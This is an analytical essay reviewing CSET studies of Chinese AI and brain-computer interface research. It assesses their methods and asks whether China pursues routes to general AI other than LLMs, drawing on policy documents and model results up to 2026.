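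The collection cannot show how much Chinese AI research is of this kind, because CSET researchers excluded thousands of papers on self-driving cars, drones, surveillance and other routine uses. They say the 850 papers do not represent Chinese AI as a whole. They also published no quality ratings for individual papers and collected no matching set from another country, so the study does not measure whether China is ahead or behind. Because the papers start in 2018, they cannot show whether the 2017 plan caused the research or scientists would have done it anyway.

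CSET's one-page *Summary of "China's Cognitive AI Research"* is bolder, describing China's claim to be building AGI as "evidenced factually in scientific publications". The papers are evidence of research on parts of the problem, which is much less than building AGI. The wording matters because the finding reached a wider audience. CSET reported that Newsweek had cited the study in an article on China's pursuit of dominance in AGI.

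The researchers recorded three or four authors per paper, usually including the first and last, and collected about 1,760 names. Only 245 appeared on two or more papers, and 32 on five or more. The researchers call this a broad talent base, but it could equally be a small group of committed scientists and a large number of students and colleagues who worked on the subject once. Incomplete searches would also make some authors appear only once, and the study has no way to separate them from those who wrote only one paper on the subject.

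Of the 20 organisations that the authors named in 2022 for their interest in AGI, 17 turned up in the collection, with an average of 25.2 papers each, compared with 3.9 for all Chinese institutions. This is not fully independent confirmation of the 2022 list, because some of the follow-up searches began with scientists from earlier CSET work, which gave organisations on the list a better chance of being found. CASIA alone had 152 papers. Without it, the average for the other 16 would be about 17, still well above 3.9, so the earlier list did pick out active places.

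Two of the three missing organisations were a Shanghai centre for brain research and the brain science laboratory with the fruit flies and monkeys. They were missing because the authors had excluded papers in which AI played only a supporting role. A closer look at the research thus removed two organisations that the 2022 list had described as pursuing general AI. The third was Horizon Robotics, which the authors describe as a smaller operation.

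### Beijing and the rest

The authors have stronger evidence for naming Beijing as the main centre. Peking University had 153 papers, CASIA 152, Tsinghua University 139 and the University of the Chinese Academy of Sciences 104. The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, founded only in 2020, had 39. These add up to 587, which the authors give as 70 per cent of the collection.

The percentage is probably too high, because a paper with authors from two of these institutions can count twice in the sum, and the five are closely linked. CASIA's director, Xu Bo, is also a dean at the University of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and Yang Yaodong, one of the ten most frequent authors, works at both Peking University and the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence. If every paper from the academy's university also listed CASIA, and every paper from the general AI institute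 also listed Peking or Tsinghua, the five would account for at most 444 papers, or 52 per cent. The authors could get the true figure from their spreadsheet by counting each paper once.

The choice of English-language sources may also have favoured Beijing, because scientists often publish in their own institution's journal. Besides two big international conferences, the researchers drew on three journals. CASIA publishes two of them, one of which succeeded the other, and the third used to belong to Zhejiang University, which ranked fifth with 61 papers. But seven of the twelve most productive institutions are in Beijing, and no plausible correction for the choice of journals would move the centre of the research elsewhere. The researchers warn that a breakthrough could still come from another city.

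Chang and her co-authors found less foreign involvement than one might expect from their earlier work on technology transfer. American affiliations appear on 66 papers, British ones on 18, and Australian and Singaporean ones on 11 each. The total across all ten foreign locations is 122, at most 14 per cent of the collection. UCLA alone has 28 claimed affiliations, which they attribute to Zhu Songchun, who ran a research centre there for 18 years before returning to China.

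CSET researchers concluded that foreign contributions support the work but don't drive it. This is sound as a statement about where the authors work, though the method favors that conclusion. Every paper had to have an author in China, and a foreign collaborator in the middle of a long list of names could go unrecorded. Shared affiliations also don't show less visible help, such as a doctorate from an American university or a method copied from a published paper.

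The authors list several other limits. They could not read Chinese theses in full, although the titles suggested that theses might be more relevant than journal articles. They lacked the resources to check all the papers' references. They also assumed that the way to general AI is to model human cognition, but accept that another way might be quicker. The collection included papers on large language models, by then the leading alternative, but the study did not focus on them.

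### Brain-computer interfaces outside medicine

In 2023, CSET researchers set aside 4,078 BCI papers by Chinese authors, only a few of which dealt specifically with AGI. The follow-up study, *Bibliometric Analysis of China's Non-Therapeutic Brain-Computer Interface Research* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2024), therefore focused on a nearer-term use of BCIs, improving the minds of healthy people. The researchers looked for papers with a "current or potential use" in cognitive enhancement, beyond restoring an ability that a patient had lost.

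Two neuroscientists, Wang and Max Riesenhuber, judged the papers independently. The collection grew in stages:

| Stage | Change | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword search: 1,562 papers, of which both experts approved 106 | +106 | 106 |
| Papers gathered separately | +35 | 141 |
| Other work by the authors and their colleagues: 473 candidates | +370 | 511 |
| Further co-authors and cited papers: 244 candidates | +173 | 684 |
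| Chinese-language papers by 30 leading authors | +25 | 709 |
| Final review by both experts | −46 | 663 |

The first row gives a share, which the 2023 study lacks. The experts agreed that about 7 per cent of an ordinary sample of Chinese BCI papers were relevant to enhancement. The acceptance rate in the third row is much higher, partly because the searching was better and partly because the standard was looser. At first both experts had to approve a paper, but in the later round the authors kept 109 papers that only one expert considered relevant.

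"Potential" is a broad term here too, since a better way of reading brain signals could help a paralysed patient type or a healthy person play a game. The authors accept this overlap and say that excluding all medical research would hide the knowledge that enhancement depends on. But many of the 663 papers may therefore be general BCI research done without enhancement in mind.

In 2023, a Chinese prize for BCI research went to 15 scientists still working in the field, and 13 of them had papers in the collection. The authors cite this overlap to support their selection, and it is good evidence that the searches found the leading people. It also suggests that a collection meant to isolate research on enhancement included much of the country's mainstream BCI science.

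The geography differs from that of the 2023 study. Tianjin University had the most papers by first author, with 95, followed by Shanghai Jiao Tong University with 55 and Tsinghua with 52. About 84 per cent of the papers had only Chinese affiliations. American scientists contributed to 50 papers, 16 of which involved the University of California San Diego. Much of San Diego's share may be due to Tzyy-Ping Jung, who has posts at both San Diego and Tianjin and is an author of 17 papers in the collection.

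The experts' reading of the papers is the most useful part of the study because it gives some indication of their quality. Most of the research used EEG, which records brain activity through electrodes on the scalp. Wang compares this to hearing a concert through a wall. Riesenhuber thought the signals were good enough to detect attention, tiredness or mood, and both he and the authors were struck by how many papers dealt with emotion. He called brain-controlled drones "gimmicks" because people fly drones much better by hand. He was more impressed by Chinese work on implants, where teams were developing everything from electrode materials to wireless transmission, and he thought it highly likely that less invasive, high-capacity devices would follow soon.

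Hannas and colleagues concluded that China embraces cognitive enhancement through brain-computer interfaces as a goal and has realistic ways to reach it. They judged that China's research with scalp electrodes is comparable to other advanced countries' and that its work on implants is close behind. The experts based this comparison on their knowledge of the field, without a matching set of foreign papers.

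The authors say that official guidelines from February 2024 state the goal unambiguously. The passages they quote define "augmentative" BCI research as work to enhance perception, cognition and movement in people with normal abilities. This definition shows that officials expect such research, but not that they have adopted it as a national aim. NeuraMatrix, a company that grew out of Tsinghua, is a clearer case because it says openly that it wants to increase the mental powers of people in general by merging human and artificial intelligence.

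## Is China taking a different route to general AI from the United States?

Chang and her co-authors concluded from the earlier studies of scientific papers that Chinese scientists were exploring several ways to build general AI. In three reports in 2025, they compared this approach with that of the United States. They argue that American companies have bet on LLMs. China builds LLMs too, but its government also backs brain-inspired AI, brain-computer interfaces and embodied AI, such as robots that learn by acting. They fear that if LLMs stall, the United States will have few alternatives and China may build general AI first.

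### Chinese doubts about LLMs

In January 2025, Hannas and colleagues collected public statements from leading Chinese AI scientists, most of whom doubted that LLMs could reach general AI by themselves. Zhu Songchun, the harshest of them, compared China's progress with LLMs to climbing Mount Everest when the real goal is the moon, and said that LLMs cannot reason about causes or mathematics. Zeng Yi, who runs a brain-inspired AI laboratory at CASIA, thinks developers must imitate the brain's structure and the workings of evolution. He is building a platform from spiking neural networks, whose artificial neurons send timed pulses as real ones do.

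Others want to keep LLMs but add to them. Tang Jie, who founded the LLM company Zhipu (now called Z.ai), thinks that making models bigger "still has a long way to go", but that human-level AI also needs a body in the world. Zhang Yaqin, a former president of Baidu, wants to combine large models with structured knowledge and the laws of physics. Huang Tiejun, who founded the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, wants systems that take in several senses in real time.

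The authors then checked whether the scientists' research matched their statements. They searched for papers published since 2021 that mentioned both general AI and LLMs, and found 78. Their lead analyst rejected 15 as off topic, and a subject expert chose 24 of the other 63 as examples of research on problems that keep LLMs from becoming general.

Some of the 24 papers do pursue something else. Two of Zeng's are about spiking networks, and another team built a chip that computes with light. But at least five offer ways to improve existing models: adapting them to specialist subjects, fine-tuning them more efficiently, teaching them from fewer examples, extending them to video, and giving users more control over the models' output. Tang wrote the paper on user control with Yang Zhilin, who later founded Moonshot AI, the maker of the Kimi LLMs. The title of one paper, from an econometrics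 journal, describes ChatGPT as the start of a new paradigm for economics and social science.

Scientists who work on a fault in LLMs have not necessarily given up on them. American companies study weak reasoning and hallucination, an LLM's tendency to state falsehoods as fact, because they want better LLMs. The authors also don't report what the other 39 papers argued, so readers cannot tell how common the doubts are.

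They also do not give figures for what China spends on each route. One official document they cite suggests that LLMs are the priority. In May 2023 Beijing's city government set out five tasks for developing general AI technology, and four of them concerned LLMs. The fifth was to explore "new paths", including embodied and brain-inspired AI.

### Zhu Songchun's value-driven AI

Zhu's Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence is the best example of a Chinese organisation that rejects the LLM route. Zhu describes LLMs as "big data, small task", because developers train them on trillions of fragments of text for one simple job. He wants the opposite, "small data, big tasks". In his view, a general AI must handle unlimited tasks, including ones nobody defined in advance. It must also set some of its own tasks and be "value-driven", rather than "data-driven" like today's models.

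A value in this sense is primarily a motive. A system that chooses its own tasks needs a reason to prefer one to another, and Zhu wants to build such reasons in. Tong Tong, an experimental AI "child" at his institute, learns by interacting with a simulated environment. The institute's test for general AI covers vision, language, cognition, movement and learning, as well as five kinds of value, from "elementary self-value" to "group value".

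Hannas and colleagues think this design suits the Communist Party. LLMs are hard to censor because nobody fully understands their inner workings, and developers mostly correct bad answers after the fact. In theory, an AI with the right values built in would keep itself within bounds as it learned. They warn that an AI driven by Party values could reinforce state ideology, "potentially forever".

The worry is reasonable for an institute that depends on the Chinese state, but the authors mostly draw the link to Party ideology themselves. In the passages they quote, Zhu talks about human values, trust and people's livelihoods. By Chang's own count, China had about 300 LLMs by mid-2024, so the Party also seems able to tolerate them.

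The authors also hold Zhu to a lower standard than his rivals. They object that fine-tuning an LLM to give acceptable answers doesn't guarantee that it will behave well on new questions. But anyone who tries to build values into a different kind of AI faces the same problem, because someone has to specify the values and then check that the system applies them as intended in unforeseen situations. The authors offer no evidence that Zhu has solved this.

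### Wuhan's social simulator

A project in Wuhan is also based on Zhu's ideas. *Wuhan's AI Development* (Hannas, Chang and Chou, 2025) describes an institute that Peking University set up there in November 2022, with Zhu as chief scientist. The institute is building a "large-scale social simulator", which had reached version 1.0 by October 2024.

Chen Shuo, who heads a laboratory at Zhu's Beijing institute, describes the simulator as a virtual society of millions of people in a realistic 3D world. AI agents with modelled values interact there, so that officials can study the long-term effects of a decision. Zhu expects it to help manage very large cities, give early warning of social problems and monitor population flow. In February 2025, 16 Tsinghua researchers described a similar test bed, which they used to study, among other things, how inflammatory messages spread.

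The authors believe the project's larger purpose is for the AI to help run the city, learn from the people it governs and develop into general AI, after which Beijing will extend the system to the rest of the country. They find it hard to imagine an outcome compatible with Western freedoms.

Zhu's own description justifies the concern about surveillance. The evidence that the simulator is a path to general AI is weaker, because the quoted developers talk mainly about forecasting and government. Hannas and colleagues say research guidelines from China's National Natural Science Foundation confirm state support for the simulator. In the passage they quote, the foundation asks for realistic simulations based on physical principles, in which AI agents can act, but doesn't mention Wuhan or a simulated society.

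The authors also illustrate the plan for a national rollout with a slogan about serving the whole country, but the slogan comes from a different organisation, Wuhan AI Research. That institute, led by CASIA, helped develop Zidong Taichu, a generative model with a claimed 100 billion parameters. So half of what the authors present as Wuhan's alternative to large models is a large model. The authors think it differs because its developers promise to make it "evolvable" in open environments, but the promise is only a goal stated on a website.

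### Robots with large-model brains

In December 2025, Hannas and colleagues widened the argument from Wuhan to the whole country, with Valentin Weber of the German Council on Foreign Relations as a co-author. They show that official support for embodied AI grew quickly:

| Date | Who | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Industry ministry | Called for a humanoid robot "brain" based on large AI models |
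| March 2024 | Chinese Association for Artificial Intelligence | Sponsored the first national conference on embodied AI |
| October 2024 | National Library of Standards | Issued a grading scale for embodied AI with AGI as the top stage |
| February 2025 | Beijing city government | Planned about 10,000 robots and an industry worth 100 billion yuan |
| March 2025 | Premier Li Qiang | Included embodied AI in the government's annual work report for the first time |
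| October 2025 | Party Central Committee | Named it as a target for accelerated development |

Beijing and Shanghai opened robot innovation centres in 2023, and both became national centres the next year. Others followed in Shenzhen, Hefei, Chengdu and elsewhere. The Beijing centre has assembled a standard dataset so that developers can run one "brain" on different machines. In Shanghai, the company AgiBot uses more than 100 human-operated robots to collect data.

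The authors also counted papers that used the term "embodied AI" or a close equivalent in their titles or abstracts between January 2022 and September 2025. Tsinghua had 43, Peking University 26 and Zhejiang University 17, which are small numbers for such large universities over almost four years. The search would miss robotics papers that don't use the term, and some of the growth may come from researchers adopting a fashionable label. The authors link a brief rise in early 2023 to the opening of the Beijing and Shanghai centres, but their own timeline shows that the Beijing centre opened in November 2023.

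China is investing heavily in robots, but the authors concede that embodiment "will not lead automatically to AGI". They also say it is hard to know how well Chinese developers can transfer skills from simulations to the real world. In a separate study, Singer and Zvenyhorodskyi (2025) found that some machines could already do a limited range of real tasks, but that neither China nor the West had the fully autonomous systems that some people imagine as the basis for embodied general AI.

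Many Chinese developers build embodied AI on top of LLMs, so it is also a poor example of an alternative to them. The industry ministry asked for robot brains based on large models. Pu Muming, who heads a neuroscience consortium, says an LLM can serve as a robot's brain. The robot maker UBTech coordinates its humanoids with a system that uses technology from R1, an LLM from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

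### What others find

The best independent support for the thesis is Zilan Qian's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, published by the newsletter ChinaTalk in 2026. She writes that American laboratories mostly expect to reach general AI by automating their own research, starting with coding. Many Chinese scientists and company heads describe a slower loop, in which an AI acts in the physical world, observes the results and updates itself.

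Chang and her co-authors describe this vision as a strategy directed by the state, whereas Qian sees a movement that began with scientists and companies and gradually gained influence in Beijing. She also suspects that necessity played a part. China has fewer advanced chips than the United States and a much stronger manufacturing base, so its researchers have good reason to favour a theory in which robots matter more than computing power.

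She also finds much overlap. Google DeepMind and other American laboratories build world models, which predict how an environment will respond to an action. Chinese companies are investing heavily in coding agents. MiniMax said in February 2026 that AI was writing 80 per cent of its new code. The Shanghai Innovation Institute, a state-backed laboratory, said its system had discovered more than 100 neural network designs in two days. Neither described its work as American-style self-improvement, though Qian thinks the two are closely similar.

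### LLMs in 2026

The case for other routes depends partly on the weaknesses of LLMs. In January 2025, Hannas and colleagues wrote that LLMs had no "reasoning engine" and that step-by-step prompting improved their answers without solving this problem. They thought LLMs might be good enough for cover letters and travel itineraries, but that this was "a far cry from GAI".

Later results contradict that judgement, showing that LLMs can clearly reason, whatever they lack internally. In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, as OpenAI (2026) announced in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. The same month, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026) refuted a central assumption about how hard certain logic problems are. One of Anthropic's Claude models had found the core algorithm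 with no human input.

The authors could reply that these systems are more than plain LLMs. Developers now also train them with reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, and Hannas and colleagues count the combination of deep learning and reinforcement learning as a success of brain-inspired AI. But if that counts as another route, American companies were already taking it, and the charge that they rely on a single approach is much weaker. Zhang Yaqin's complaint that LLMs don't understand the physical world is harder to dismiss, since a mathematical proof doesn't test that understanding.

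The authors' point about hallucination has held up better. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, measures how often a model guesses when it cannot answer a question correctly. It put the rate at 59 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). A month earlier, it had reported 50 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5, 11 per cent for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4 per cent for Gemini 4 Argon in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). The problem persists, but the low rates for Google's models are hard to reconcile with the authors' view that attempts to fix it had reached a dead end.

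In late 2026 the strongest publicly available LLMs are American. The best Chinese ones are some months behind but lead among models that anyone can download. In *Why Washington fears China's open source AI*, a Brookings explainer, Chan discusses what one of these Chinese models, Moonshot's Kimi K3, means for Washington and Silicon Valley. In *The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier*, Fedasiuk (2026) expects China's most powerful models to stop being freely downloadable. China has come closest to the United States by building LLMs, the route that Chang and her co-authors consider America's risky bet.

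### Does Beijing want general AI?

Another objection is that China's leaders are not trying to build general AI. Chan (2026) told a House committee in April that Chinese policymakers want to use AI as a powerful tool and that AGI is not their goal. The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* (2025) makes a similar case, contrasting China's long-term development goals with Silicon Valley's pursuit of superintelligence.

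Much of the dispute is about the "AI+" plan that the State Council issued in August 2025. *PLA Daily Translation*, a post on the forum LessWrong, presents it as a policy for spreading AI through the economy, with adoption targets of 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. The post also cites Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher who found little evidence of a top-down Chinese AGI programme, though he could not see into the defence sector. Johnson (2025) interprets the same plan as making AGI-linked targets part of national policy, and calls AGI a top Party priority.

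Hannas and Chang responded to the view that China puts applications first in an August 2025 article for CSET. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led the Pentagon's AI centre, had praised China for putting AI to practical use while American companies chased AGI. Hannas and Chang agreed about the American companies but said that China was pursuing both applications and AGI. A robot in a factory earns money and gathers experience that could make AI more general. In their December report, Hannas and colleagues add that profits from applications could pay for research, and that China plans to fund research this way with medical brain-computer interfaces.

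This shows that the two goals are compatible, but not how much Beijing wants the second. Its latest Five-Year Plan, from March 2026, partly supports the authors. Officials wrote that China should "explore pathways" toward general AI and listed this separately from general-purpose large models. But Qian, who calls Beijing "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled", points out that general AI does not appear in the plan's executive summary and that the government's AI agenda for 2026 puts deployment first.

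Chinese companies are more openly committed. Thompson (2026), in *How China Thinks About AI*, cites a leaked transcript from May 2026 in which DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors he was devoted to building AGI. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute told Thompson that Chinese firms take the goal more seriously than most people believe, but said his own view was an outlier.

Part of the disagreement is about translation. In an interview with Mercy Kuo of The Diplomat, Hannas and Chang called it a myth that China means something different by general AI. They said their team had studied thousands of Chinese documents and found that writers use 通用人工智能 and "AGI" interchangeably. Yet a CSET translator preferred the broader meaning and translated the term as "general purpose AI" in a text by Zhu, citing Hannas and Chang's 2022 report.

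The authors had changed their minds, or at least their emphasis. Even so, a note to their December report cites the term's literal meaning, "general-use", to argue that practical applications are part of the Chinese concept. These positions are hard to reconcile, because if the term means exactly what "AGI" means in English, its literal meaning is weak evidence about Chinese strategy.

### Chang's forecast

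Chang gave her own view of the competition in July 2024, when Kuo asked whether China could lead the world in AI by 2030. "It is plausible, even probable," she replied, and went through three factors:

- Data: roughly even. China supposedly has more, but quality is a problem, and the whole world is running out of text to train on.
- Computing: an American lead, because export controls limit China's access to advanced chips. Chang expected this to shrink as China bought through third parties, wrote more efficient algorithms and developed its own chips.
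- Talent: a Chinese lead, measured by papers, conference presentations, graduates, university rankings and patents. More than a third of AI researchers in the United States also come from China.

Chang called the race a draw "with the momentum in China's favor". That makes Chinese leadership plausible, but calling it "probable" assumes the momentum will last. Most of her measures of talent also reflect quantity rather than quality.

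Her expectation about chips has proved fairly accurate. According to Harvard Kennedy School, Chinese suppliers had less than 10 per cent of the country's AI chip market before the 2022 export controls and nearly 50 per cent three years later, and DeepSeek has optimised its V4 model for Huawei's chips. But Chinese suppliers can gain market share without providing enough computing power, and Thompson reports that China is still well behind the United States in computing and data centres.

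In the same interview, Chang called LLMs a "one-horse paradigm" that might reach a dead end. But she thought brain-inspired models able to learn from little data might eventually "marry up with LLMs", which would make genuine AGI a real possibility. This claim is more modest than saying that China and the United States are taking different routes, and it fits the Chinese evidence better.

Apart from monitoring, the authors mainly recommend that the American government and research institutions support several approaches to general AI. They say that commercial interest in LLMs has already made it harder for American academics to pursue anything else. They point to China's solar industry, which the government backed early and which now makes at least 75 per cent of the world's solar panels.

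Solar panels already worked when China scaled up production, whereas no other route has yet produced an AI as broadly capable as the leading LLMs. The comparison is therefore a weak argument for a huge programme. The case for modest public funding of research that companies neglect is stronger, and it would hold even if China weren't funding such research. The authors don't say how much the government should spend or on which projects.
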